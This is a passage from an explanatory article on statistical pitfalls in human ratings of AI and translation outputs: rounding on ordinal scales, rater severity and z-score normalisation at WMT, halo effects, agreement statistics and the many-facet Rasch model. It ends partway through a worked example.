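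However, all these data came from an ordered-probit model, the same kind of model that did best in the comparison. Its advantage could be smaller on real ratings, which may not follow a bell curve with fixed thresholds. The simulated systems also differed only by a shift in latent quality. This ruled out reversals, so the results cover only missed differences. The smallest simulated difference was a quarter of the distance between thresholds, so the results don't show how often each model produces false positives when there is no difference.

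Ethayarajh and Jurafsky go further, claiming that rounding alone can give the worse system the higher mean rating, even when the categories are evenly spaced. If a rater rounds quality up to the next category, a system's mean rating is its mean quality plus the average amount that rounding adds. The order reverses when rounding adds more to the worse system than to the better one, by more than the better system's lead in mean quality. In the earlier example of rounding, the worse pair of outputs gained 0.9 on average and the better pair, which led by only 0.4, gained nothing.

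Averages would mislead in this way only if one system's outputs lay mostly just above the cut-offs between categories and the other's mostly just below. When quality varies smoothly over several categories, rounding adds about half a category to both systems' averages, so its effect on the difference between them largely cancels out. Kaiser and Lepinteur report some supporting evidence. They asked people about life satisfaction on both a discrete and a continuous scale, and the regression coefficients were nearly identical.

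Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also ran an experiment, with models that are now several generations old. In 2022 they asked 90 crowdworkers to read stories by four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and by human writers, for five prompts each. The crowdworkers rated each story from 1 to 5 and also compared the systems using system-level probabilistic assessment, a method the paper proposes. In this method, each person reads several outputs from two systems and estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the first is the better writer. The researchers average these estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%. Each reader therefore decides how much a terrible story should count against several good ones.

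Earlier research led Ethayarajh and Jurafsky to expect five results: readers would prefer each GPT-3 model's writing to that of the next smaller model, prefer human writing to the smallest model's, and have no preference between human writing and the largest model's.

| Comparison | Expected result | Difference in mean rating | Average estimated chance that the first is better |
|---|---|---|---|
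| Second-smallest and smallest GPT-3 | First better | +0.64 | 68.8% |
| Second-largest and second-smallest | First better | +0.32 | 63.0% |
| Largest and second-largest | First better | +0.24 | 57.5% |
| Smallest GPT-3 and human | Second better | −0.82 | 42.0% |
| Human and largest GPT-3 | No preference | −0.39 | 54.4% |

By the paper's count, the new method recovered all five expected results and the mean ratings only two. The mean ratings did put the four models in the expected order, but two of the gaps were not significant, and readers rated the largest model above the human writers. The count also depends on a lenient significance level of 10%. At the usual 5%, the preference for the largest model over humans and the new method's result for the smallest model are no longer significant, so the new method recovers four results and the mean ratings three.

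Ethayarajh and Jurafsky blame distorted ratings rather than sample size, because they calculate that their tests had a power of almost 1 at the observed differences. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since tests that powerful would normally have found those differences significant. With the new method, raters also compare two systems directly, which may reveal small differences better than separate ratings do, whether or not anyone averages those ratings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the method estimates only how likely a preference is, not how strong.

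### Differences between differences

Evaluators often want to know whether a system's advantage depends on something else, such as the type of prompt. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Testing for an interaction is much more sensitive to the rating scale than a simple comparison, because it requires comparing the sizes of two differences at different places on the scale.

Take the thresholds from the earlier example and let σ be 1 throughout. A new model is one latent unit better than the old one, on easy and hard prompts alike:

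| Prompts | Latent means, old and new | Mean ratings, old and new | Gain in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 and 1 | 4.44 and 4.90 | 0.46 |
| Hard | −1.5 and −0.5 | 2.66 and 3.97 | 1.31 |

Mean ratings rise for both easy and hard prompts, so the simple comparison is right for each type. But the gain looks almost three times as large on hard prompts, because most outputs for easy prompts already had a 5 and could not be rated higher. A developer who missed this might conclude that the new model has become especially good at difficult tasks.

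Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, show that rounding creates interactions even in the middle of a scale. Suppose a hidden score is 2.2, the cut-off between a 2 and a 3 is 2.5, and each of two attributes adds 0.2. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The effects add up in the hidden score, but in the ratings the attributes seem to have an effect only in combination.

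Rahul and colleagues studied audits of language models that fill in personality and mood questionnaires about fictional Indians. Auditors look for interactions between attributes, such as a model treating a poor Dalit woman differently from what its separate reactions to caste, class and gender would predict. The researchers used real model answers to build 150 datasets in which the effects of attributes only added up, then rounded the scores to the questionnaires' 4-point and 5-point scales. Their own test examines 738 pairs of attributes and should detect any interaction in no more than 5% of such datasets, but it detected at least one in 40% of the rounded datasets. Excluding the pairs in which rounding alone creates a detectable interaction, about three per dataset, lowers the figure to 20%. The existing methods they tried produced false findings in 73% of datasets or more.

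Rahul and colleagues ran a control that supports their explanation. When they kept the coarse answer categories but made the expected answers additive again, the error rate returned to between 3.0% and 6.5% in the 13 settings they describe. The interactions were therefore real features of the rounded answers, but not of the underlying scores. Human ratings of AI outputs may contain more random variation, which smooths out some of the jumps at the cut-offs, but compression near the top of a scale affects them too. Rahul and colleagues advise auditors to confirm any single interaction with an ordinal model.

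### What ordinal regression fixes and what it still assumes

Ordinal regression is the general method behind the ordered-probit model. The researcher lets the latent mean depend on the system, the type of prompt or anything else of interest, and estimates the thresholds from the ratings. In the sample that Syiem and Velloso examined, linear regressions were still slightly more common than ordinal ones, 13 to 10. Evaluation software for language models has begun to include ordinal regression. The package in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) fits an ordered-logit model to scores from grading rubrics. This model is similar to the ordered probit but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

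This removes the need to assume that neighbouring categories are equally far apart. The model also accounts for the ends of the scale. If its assumptions hold, it recovers the equal gains on easy and hard prompts in the example above, because it compares them on the latent scale.

Models that use a latent scale still have some of the problems of averaging. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researcher has to fix them, usually by giving one group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in quality only if we assume that quality follows the chosen curve. Schnuerch and colleagues point out that two sets of ratings may differ by a constant shift under a normal curve but not under a curve of another shape. The finding that one set is above the other throughout, however, does not depend on the curve. Kaiser and Lepinteur note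 that, according to the economists Bond and Lang, ordered-probit and ordered-logit results can be reversed in much the same way as averages.

Standard ordinal regression also assumes that all systems have the same spread. It would rank system B above system A if fitted to their ratings, as the means do. Only a model with a separate spread for each system would rank A first. Bürkner and Vuorre explain how to fit such a model, but the ranking can then depend on which of the two models the analyst chooses.

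A further assumption is that groups differ by the same amount all along the scale. In the stem-cell survey, people with liberal beliefs chose "definitely" over "probably" more often than moderates did, but the two groups differed little in their choices between the lower categories. A single shift describes this pattern poorly, so Bürkner and Vuorre use another kind of ordinal model, common in item response theory, that predicts the choice between two neighbouring categories.

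The basic model uses the same thresholds for every rater. If one rater gives a 4 to outputs that another would give a 3, and the two rated different systems, the difference between the raters appears as a difference between the systems. Howcroft and Rieser allowed for this by giving each rater an offset, which moves all of that rater's thresholds up or down by the same amount.

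## What happens to a comparison when raters differ in severity?

Rater severity is a tendency to give lower scores than other raters give to outputs of the same quality. According to *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017), researchers generally consider it the most widespread and damaging rater habit. A rater may also show centrality, keeping to the middle categories, or restriction of range, keeping to a narrow band elsewhere on the scale, such as the top. Drift is a change in a rater's habits over time, for instance when a tired rater becomes harsher. The table gives invented ratings of the same six outputs on a 7-point scale, in the order the raters read them.

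| Rater | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 6, 2, 5, 3, 7, 4 | 4.50 |
| Severe | 5, 1, 4, 2, 6, 3 | 3.50 |
| Central | 5, 3, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 4.17 |
| Restricted to the top | 7, 5, 6, 6, 7, 6 | 6.17 |
| Drifting | 6, 2, 5, 2, 5, 2 | 3.67 |

The drifting rater matches the typical one for three outputs and ends two points lower. Over the whole session this rater's mean is close to the severe rater's, so the mean alone can't tell them apart. (Halo, the spillover from one dimension to another, can't show up in ratings of a single dimension.)

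Real raters produce similar patterns. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) examined scores from 0 to 100 that people gave translations for WMT, a yearly conference where research groups compare their translation systems. In 2022, all raters for a language pair scored the same set of about 100 sentences, so differences between their scores can't come from the translations. One English–Japanese rater never went below 52, although most of the others gave some scores under 25. Another rater gave only scores from 83 to 87. A third put 98 of 100 scores close to 33, 67 or 100, where the slider had labelled marks.

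Drift is harder to establish. The raters' averages varied across the later batches of translations, but Knowles and Lo could not determine whether the raters had changed or the batches differed in quality. To separate the two, researchers would have to show raters some of the same outputs again.

### Severity among trained raters

Training reduces differences in severity but doesn't remove them. Wu (2017), in *Some IRT-based analyses for interpreting rater effects*, analysed a university entrance examination in which 20 raters scored essays by 886 students. Two raters scored each essay from 0 to 8. The harshest and the most lenient rater were 1.35 logits apart, or more than one point on the scale. The middle ten raters were within 0.65 logits of each other.

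Raters can differ in severity even when they only mark answers right or wrong. In *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment* (Eckes, 2020), nine raters and one expert marked the same 200 people's short answers in a German listening test. The nine were licensed, trained and regularly monitored, and they had a list of correct answers. They still differed significantly in severity, though less than raters of writing or speaking usually do. Normally only one of them marks each candidate's answers, on the assumption that such differences are negligible.

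Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish expect rater effects to cause larger problems in AI evaluation than at testing companies. Testing companies employ very large pools of trained raters, many of whom make a career of it, and some research has found few large rater effects in those pools. AI developers often hire raters through crowdsourcing platforms or for temporary projects, so their pools may be smaller, less well trained and less motivated. An unusual rater has more influence in a smaller pool. If raters share the work equally, each supplies about 7% of the ratings in a pool of 15, but only 0.3% in a pool of 300.

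This contrast describes typical practice, with exceptions on both sides. Wu's examination had only 20 raters, and translation evaluations often use professional translators. But professionals differ too. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues compared professional translators who had marked errors in the same translations, and they suspect that much of the difference in scores came from harshness, with one rater calling an error major where another called it minor.

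### A false difference between equal systems

Suppose that systems A and B are equally good. A lenient rater gives the outputs of either system a 4 on average, and a severe rater gives them a 3. The lenient rater scores 80% of A's outputs and 20% of B's, and the severe rater scores the rest:

mean(A) = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8

mean(B) = 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.2

The lenient rater gave 0.8 of one system's ratings and 0.2 of the other's, so the one-point difference in severity produces a false difference of 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6. Such an uneven split can easily arise, for example when a team evaluates a new model months after the old one and most of the raters have changed.

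More ratings under the same assignment make the false difference look more certain. If each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1 around that rater's mean, the usual 95% confidence intervals are as follows:

| Ratings per system | Expected difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | −0.07 to 1.27 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.53 to 0.67 |

With 20 ratings per system, the interval still includes the true difference of zero, but with 2,000 it is so narrow that it excludes it. The calculation allows for chance variation, which averages out as ratings accumulate, but not for the bias from assigning raters unequally, which stays the same size.

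The false difference disappears if each rater scores the same share of both systems. If the lenient rater scores half of each, both means are 3.5, and if the lenient rater scores 80% of each, both are 3.8. The means still depend on who did the rating, so they aren't comparable with means from a different group of raters. Even with this balance, a false difference can appear if a rater is harsher towards one system than the other.

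Balance does not remove the effect of centrality either. In the first table, the typical rater scores the first output four points higher than the second, while the central rater scores it only two points higher. A central rater who scores both systems equally often will usually favour the better one but understate its lead.

### Subtracting each rater's mean

A common way to correct for an unbalanced assignment is to subtract each rater's mean from that rater's scores. In the example above, both raters then average 0 for both systems, which removes the false difference. A z-score also divides the result by the standard deviation of the rater's scores, so that raters who use a wide range don't count for more than those who use a narrow one. *ELQA* (2022), a study of questions and answers about English, used z-scores because some raters may be more generous than others even if they rank the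 systems the same way. Its raters saw five answers to each question, three from systems and two from people, so they all judged a similar mix.

Subtracting each rater's mean can remove real differences between systems if the raters didn't score a similar mix of outputs. Suppose the two raters are equally severe, so their scores need no correction, and A's outputs are worth 4 on average while B's are worth 3. If one rater scores only A and the other only B, subtracting their means leaves both systems at 0. With the 80/20 assignment, the raters' means are 3.8 and 3.2 only because one of them saw more of the better system. Subtracting those means shrinks A's lead from 1 point to 0.64.

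A better method is to compare A with B within each rater's scores and then average the differences. With the 80/20 assignment, this correctly gives 0 when only the raters differ and 1 when only the systems differ. A regression that estimates rater and system effects together does the same for many raters, and the many-facet Rasch model does it in logits. But if one rater scored only A and the other only B, and nothing else connects them, no calculation can separate the rater effect from the system effect, because means of 4 and 3 could equally come from a more lenient rater or a better system.

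Subtraction also treats severity as the same number of points everywhere on the scale, which fails near the ends. On a 5-point scale, a lenient rater who would add a point to every score gives 4, 5 and 5 to outputs that others rate 3, 4 and 5, because there is no 6. Subtracting a point gives 3, 4 and 4, which leaves the best two outputs tied. In OpenAI's summarisation data, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that most raters seldom used the low categories and tended to give 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence, so many scores could go no higher. Logits avoid these limits, but Wu expects logits and raw scores to give similar results for the size of rater effects relative to other influences.

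Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. For the WMT rater who used only the values from 83 to 87, the standard deviation is about 0.8, so one point becomes 1.3 standard deviations. A rater whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 would need to move the slider 26 points to get the same change. Knowles and Lo point out that one point may be only about six pixels on the screen, so z-scores can turn a slight hand movement into a large difference in measured quality.

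### Normalisation in machine translation

The conditions that z-scores depend on can change, as they did at WMT. In 2017 it began to standardise each rater's scores in its main human evaluation. Raters judged single sentences in batches of 100, and almost every batch included all the systems. In 2019 the organisers began to present sentences in document order so that raters could consider the context. Because the texts were longer and there were often ten or more systems, many batches could no longer include every system.

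*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) illustrates the problem with batches of four scores. A score of 50 has a z-score of 0 in a batch of 25, 50, 50 and 75, 0.39 in a batch of 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch of 25, 50, 75 and 100. A translation can therefore get a higher z-score next to bad translations than next to good ones, even if the rater's standards never change.

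To see whether this affected real rankings, Knowles removed the human translations that raters had scored alongside the systems and recalculated the z-scores. If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, the order of the remaining systems should not change. It changed in 18 of 25 rankings based on documents, but in only 4 of 21 based on separate sentences. Many of the changes were swaps between systems with similar scores, so they don't show that the rankings were useless.

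Some changes did affect which differences counted as significant. In the 2020 English–German ranking, Knowles lowered only the scores of the human translations, so the raters' scores for two systems, AFRL and PROMT, stayed the same. When she divided the human translations' scores by 1.25 or 1.5, AFRL came out significantly better than PROMT, but when she divided them by 2, PROMT came out significantly better.

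Knowles and Lo propose calculating each rater's mean and standard deviation from a shared set of translations, then applying them to the rest of that rater's scores. Differences between those means then reflect the raters, not the material. However, the shared set takes up a large share of the rating if raters do little other work. In 2022, all 17 English–Japanese raters completed the shared set, but the median rater completed only four more batches.

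Riley and colleagues tested how normalisation and the assignment of raters together affect the stability of system rankings. For each document, the same three professional translators had marked errors in every system's translation, and a formula converted the errors into scores. Riley and colleagues drew subsets of these scores to simulate many smaller studies, then calculated the probability that a repeat study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that the first study had found significantly different. For English–German, this probability roughly doubled when one rater scored all systems' translations of a document, compared with unrestricted assignment. Normalising with z-scores helped most when the assignment was unbalanced and often added little when it was good, so they recommend it only weakly. They also acknowledge that a more stable ranking could still be further from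 the true one.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), another translation study, also found that comparisons were more accurate when the same raters scored every system. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, rely entirely on this design. Their raters scored ten English–Japanese translations of each document, one of them by a human translator, and the ranking uses plain averages. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 17 to 20 points out of 100, which includes both severity and random disagreement. A constant difference in severity doesn't affect the ranking, because everyone who scores a document scores all of its translations.

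Z-scores are still used, for example in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025). Another option is to average several raters' scores for each output. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that averages of three raters' scores varied less than single ratings and slightly changed the ranking of systems.

### What agreement statistics miss

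Researchers usually check raters with agreement statistics, but these can hide differences in severity. A correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. A constant difference between the scores doesn't affect it, so the typical and severe raters in the first table have a correlation of 1.

Weighted kappa does respond to differences in level. It compares the disagreement between two raters with what would be expected if each kept the same set of scores but assigned them to outputs at random. In the common version, which squares the disagreements, it equals

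κ = 2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

A difference between the means makes the denominator larger and kappa smaller. For the raters in the first table, the results are:

| Compared with the typical rater | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Central | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Restricted to the top | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Drifting | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Kappa falls for all four raters, but its value does not identify the cause. A rater who always scored two points below the typical one would have a kappa of 0.59, almost the same as the central rater. Subtracting the mean would fully correct the harsher rater's scores but leave the central rater's scores just as compressed.

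In OpenAI's data, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found weighted kappas ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy, although two raters gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time. They attribute the low kappas to skewed scores. When most summaries get a 7, two raters will often agree by chance, and the few disagreements lower kappa considerably.

Correlation is still useful for deciding whether a correction for severity makes sense. Among the English–Japanese raters in Knowles and Lo's study, the median rank correlation between two raters was 0.25, and the lowest was −0.10. If two raters rank the same translations so differently, moving one rater's scores up or down won't make the two raters agree.

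High agreement does not establish accuracy either, since two raters who overlook the same invented fact in every summary can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Correlation* that agreement statistics treat raters as interchangeable and are not designed to detect systematic errors. To find a shared error, researchers need evidence from outside the group of raters, such as a careful check of the summaries against their sources.

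## Can ratings of separate qualities be told apart?

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo in a 1920 study of ratings of army officers. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the scores for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character. When eight judges rated the same men, ratings of flying ability and general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67.

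Intelligent cadets may make better leaders, but there is no obvious reason for them to have much better physiques. A halo effect more likely explains why the ratings of these qualities rose together, with the judge forming an overall opinion of each man and letting it influence every score.

Scores for separate qualities can legitimately be similar. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, distinguish true halo, where the qualities really go together, from illusory halo, where the rater creates the similarity. A summary that omits the main event of an article may be both incomplete and hard to follow, so low scores for coverage and coherence would both be correct. But if a rater annoyed by a clumsy first sentence also takes a point off for accuracy, the halo is illusory. Illusory halo can also arise from one conspicuous feature, such as neat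 handwriting, or because a rater doesn't understand how two dimensions differ.

A high correlation between ratings on two dimensions does not show which kind of halo is present. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotaped performances. The sets differed widely in how closely the qualities were really related, but only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations between the ratings.

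### One rater or two

A comparison between raters can separate part of the illusory halo. Suppose each rating is the sum of the output's quality on that dimension (q), this rater's overall impression of the output (h) and noise. Suppose also that the impression is unrelated to the qualities and that different raters form theirs independently. If one person rates both dimensions, the two scores share the impression, but if two people rate one dimension each, they do not. For standardised ratings, which have a variance of 1:

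correlation within a rater = cov(q₁, q₂) + var(h)

correlation across raters = cov(q₁, q₂)

If ratings of accuracy and coherence correlate at 0.70 within raters and 0.40 across raters, the shared impression accounts for 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 of the variance in each rating.

Noise lowers the correlation, so 0.40 understates how closely the two qualities are related. Suppose two raters' scores for the same dimension correlate at 0.50. Quality then makes up 0.50 of the variance, the impression 0.30 and noise 0.20, and the correlation between the qualities themselves is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In this example accuracy and coherence are closely related, but the ratings also contain a good deal of illusory halo.

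Rater severity can distort the comparison. A harsh rater gives low scores on both dimensions, so pooling raters raises the within-rater correlation even if no rater's judgement of an output on one dimension affects their score for it on the other. Calculating the correlations separately for each rater, or each pair of raters, avoids this.

Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, compared raters who scored one quality with raters who scored four, using 2,000 school essays. Each of four groups of 40 raters scored a different quality: development of ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as correct spelling. A fifth group of 40 scored all four. For every essay, the researchers drew two raters from each group and added their scores.

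| Qualities | Correlation, separate raters | Correlation, same raters |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organisation and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Organisation and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

All six correlations were 0.12 to 0.17 higher when the same people scored all the qualities. The effect on a single rater's scores is probably larger, because adding two raters' scores together makes each rater's own impression count for less. The reported agreement between raters implies a correlation between development and organisation of about 0.64 when one rater scores both and 0.42 when different raters do. Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to the groups at random, and the fifth group was older than the others, but raters within each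 group agreed with each other about equally often.

The four qualities still did not look independent when different people scored each one. After correcting for noise, Lai and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.99 between voice and organisation. They conclude that the essays supported at most two distinguishable scores, one for conventions and one for everything else. These two scores had a correlation of 0.85.

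Ratings of employees show a similar pattern. *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) combined 90 years of studies and still found a general factor after controlling for halo and three other sources of error. People who are good at one part of a job apparently tend to be good at the others.

### Wording that sways every rater

The correlation that remains across raters may also include illusory halo. If a confident tone makes every reader more inclined to believe a text, it raises everyone's accuracy scores along with their scores for other dimensions. This effect adds equally to the correlations within and across raters, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out. Only an experiment that changes the wording can detect it.

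Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran such an experiment with language models. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. They were given a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers, who were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each output contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked some of the outputs themselves. The table leaves out refusals to answer.

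| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, crowdworkers | Outputs with factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the instruction became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The crowdworkers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious outputs, but at less than a tenth of it in authoritative ones.

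The researchers' figures are rough. They checked 300 outputs for factual errors, or about 60 per instruction if split evenly among the study's five versions, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is a difference of about seven outputs. They also knew what they were testing. The instruction changed content as well as tone, since cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But a difference in content alone should have moved both error rates in the same direction.

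Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of outputs in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language, a difference that was not significant. The researchers found errors in 25.0% of the simple outputs and 18.6% of the complex ones.

Another part of the study tested halo without changing the tone. Crowdworkers saw some outputs next to the wrong prompt. These should score badly for relevance but contain no more false statements than the same model's other outputs. Crowdworkers were explicitly asked about factual errors "regardless of what the request said", but they still marked more factual errors, and more self-contradictions, in the misplaced outputs. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly decide a response is bad and then expect to find errors in it. They think precise instructions, examples and training could reduce the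 effect.

### Finding individual halo raters

A research team may also want to know which of its raters fail to separate the dimensions. Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater’s illusory halo effects*, developed a model that sorts raters into a normal group and a halo group. It extends the many-facet Rasch model, in which output quality, dimension difficulty and rater severity add up in logits. For a normal rater j who scores an output on dimension i, the log-odds of category k over the category below are

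θ − δᵢ − τᵢₖ − ρⱼ

where θ is the quality of the output, δᵢ is the difficulty of the dimension, τᵢₖ is the threshold for the category and ρⱼ is the rater's severity. For a halo rater, the model replaces the separate difficulties and thresholds with one set for all dimensions:

θ − τₖ* − ρⱼ

Suppose an output has θ = 0, the rater has average severity and the thresholds are all 0. One dimension is easy (δ = −1) and another is hard (δ = 1). When choosing between two neighbouring categories, a normal rater picks the higher one 73% of the time on the easy dimension and 27% of the time on the hard one. A halo rater picks it 50% of the time on both. If the two dimensions were equally difficult, both kinds of rater would behave identically and the model could not distinguish them.

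This idea of halo is narrower than Thorndike's, because the model has no term for a rater's impression of a particular output. A rater who is always stricter about accuracy than about coherence can look normal, even if they give a charming reply an extra point on both. A rater who carefully separates the two in each output may look like a halo rater if their average scores for the two are equal.

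Eckes and Jin report that the model assigned over 99% of raters to the correct group in simulations. Jin and Chiu report that the model needs enough rated texts per rater and works better with more dimensions. In three real datasets, Jin and Chiu also found illusory halo even among experienced raters, but less of it when there were more dimensions to score.

Eckes and Jin applied the model to essays from TestDaF, a German exam for international applicants to universities in Germany. The model estimates each rater's probability of belonging to the halo group.

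| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| People who wrote essays | 307 | 206 |
| Raters | 18 | 12 |
| Dimensions | 3 | 9 |
| Raters with a halo probability above 0.5 | 1 (0.74) | 5 (0.59, 0.64, 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00) |
| Average change in a person's rank | 1.3 places | 0.8 places |

Eckes and Jin consider the evidence of halo strong enough for only three raters, all in the second dataset. The halo model did not fit either dataset better than the standard one, and allowing for halo had little effect on the results. Allowing for centrality had more effect in an earlier analysis of the same essays, moving people by about four places in the first dataset and three and a half in the second.

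These results don't rule out halo in the other raters, because they scored only about 30 to 36 essays each on average, and in the first dataset two of the three dimensions were almost equally difficult. Researchers are also looking for signs of halo outside the scores. For example, *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) uses recorded rating times.

### What a high alpha means

Researchers often summarise how closely several dimensions go together with Cronbach's alpha. For standardised ratings of k dimensions with an average correlation of r, it equals

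α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report a mean alpha of 0.85 for the four dimensions in OpenAI's summarisation ratings, ranging from 0.77 to 0.92 across the 19 systems. By this formula, 0.85 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of dimensions. They also found that a single factor described the four scores well. They treat both results as support for placing the scores on one quality scale, at least in a proof of concept.

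Halo could produce the same results. For most summaries, all four scores came from one rater, so the correlations are mostly within-rater. An average correlation of 0.59 could come entirely from strong relationships between the qualities. It could equally come from a covariance of 0.29 between the qualities plus a shared impression that accounts for 0.30 of the variance.

Another of their results suggests that raters contributed to the similarity between scores on different dimensions. Two people's scores for the same summary on the same dimension had a weighted kappa of 0.50 at most. One rater's scores for two different dimensions therefore seem to resemble each other more than two raters' scores for the same dimension do. Related qualities alone can't explain this, but a rater's severity can, and so can a single impression of the summary that affects both scores. The comparison is approximate,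 because weighted kappa is not a correlation. Since 371 of the summaries had at least two raters, an analyst could test this directly by correlating one rater's scores on one dimension with another rater's scores on a different dimension.

The question about overall quality raises alpha further. OpenAI told raters that their answer to it could take the other three dimensions into account. If coherence, accuracy and coverage each correlate at 0.40 with one another, alpha is 0.67. An overall score that is the average of the three would correlate at 0.77 with each of them, and adding it would raise alpha to 0.85, although it contains no new information.

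### Reading a scorecard

Many evaluations report one mean rating per dimension. Averaging over many raters and outputs largely removes impressions that raters form independently, but not impressions that they all share. Suppose an update makes a chatbot's replies sound more confident, which adds 0.3 points to the mean on every dimension, but also makes them less accurate, which takes 0.1 points off the mean for accuracy. The mean for accuracy then rises by 0.2 points and the mean for coherence by 0.3. A developer who treats these as two separate improvements counts one change of tone twice and misses the loss of accuracy.

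Differences between dimensions can be more informative than the scores themselves. If an impression adds the same amount to both dimensions, subtracting one score from the other cancels it out. In the example, the subtraction correctly shows that accuracy fell by 0.1 relative to coherence, but it can't show which of the two changed. Subtraction doesn't help when raters ignore the distinction between the dimensions and give similar scores on both, because this hides the difference as well.

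Having different people score each dimension removes the part of the halo that is specific to each rater, but it costs more. A cheaper option is to have raters score one dimension for every response before they start on the next. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, a study of university admissions, recommends that assessors score the parts of applications in this order. Neither method stops a persuasive tone from influencing every rater, so evaluators need to check accuracy against sources.

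It is also useful to get overall scores from people who don't rate the separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers for only an overall score and another group to check for errors as well. Falcon 40B had the highest average in the first group, at 3.79 against 3.76 for MPT 30B, but in the second group MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66. Overall scores were also more closely related to almost every type of error when the same people had checked for the errors. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which the checklist changes what raters pay attention to. But halo would have the same effect, because these raters gave both judgements, and the design can't separate halo from priming.

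Even when the overall scores came from different people, some important failings had little effect on them. Refusing to answer lowered the scores most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. An overall score can show how satisfied raters were with an output, but it is a poor substitute for a separate check of accuracy. Averaging it with the other dimensions also double-counts whatever impressed the raters.

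## How does the many-facet Rasch model work?

The many-facet Rasch model combines output quality, dimension difficulty, rater severity and category thresholds additively, in logits. A facet is any factor that affects ratings systematically, such as the raters or the dimensions. John Michael Linacre published the model in 1989, building on three earlier models.

### From right answers to ratings

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for tests with right and wrong answers. If P is the probability of a right answer, then

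log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ

where θ is the person's ability and δ is the difficulty of the question.

Under this model, a comparison between two questions doesn't depend on who answers them. If their difficulties are 0 and 1, and a person gets exactly one of them right, the odds that it was the easier one are e¹, or about 2.72 to 1, because θ cancels out. So about 73% of the people who get exactly one right will get the easier one right, whether the group is strong or weak. Psychometricians call this property invariance, and it holds only as far as the data fit the model.

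In 1978 David Andrich extended the model to ordered categories. His rating-scale model describes the choice between category k and the category below it:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − τₖ

For ratings, θ is the quality of the output and δ is the difficulty of the dimension. The threshold τₖ is the extra difficulty of getting a rating of k instead of k − 1, and it is the same for every dimension. Geoff Masters's partial-credit model of 1982 gives each dimension its own thresholds. OpenAI's accuracy ratings might need separate thresholds because they had a cap at 5 and the coherence ratings did not.

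Linacre added the rater:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

A higher θ makes high ratings more likely, and a higher δ, ρ or τₖ makes them less likely. "Severe" therefore means only that a rater tends to give low ratings. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies the model to ratings of hate speech, where higher categories mean more hatefulness. Severe raters in that study are the more tolerant ones, because they need more evidence before they call a comment hateful.

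### One output, two raters

Suppose an output has θ = 1 on a dimension with δ = 0, and a 4-point scale has thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. A lenient rater has ρ = −0.5, so θ − δ − ρ = 1.5. Subtracting each threshold in turn gives the log-odds of each rating over the one below it, which are 3 for a rating of 2, 1.5 for a rating of 3, and 0 for a rating of 4.

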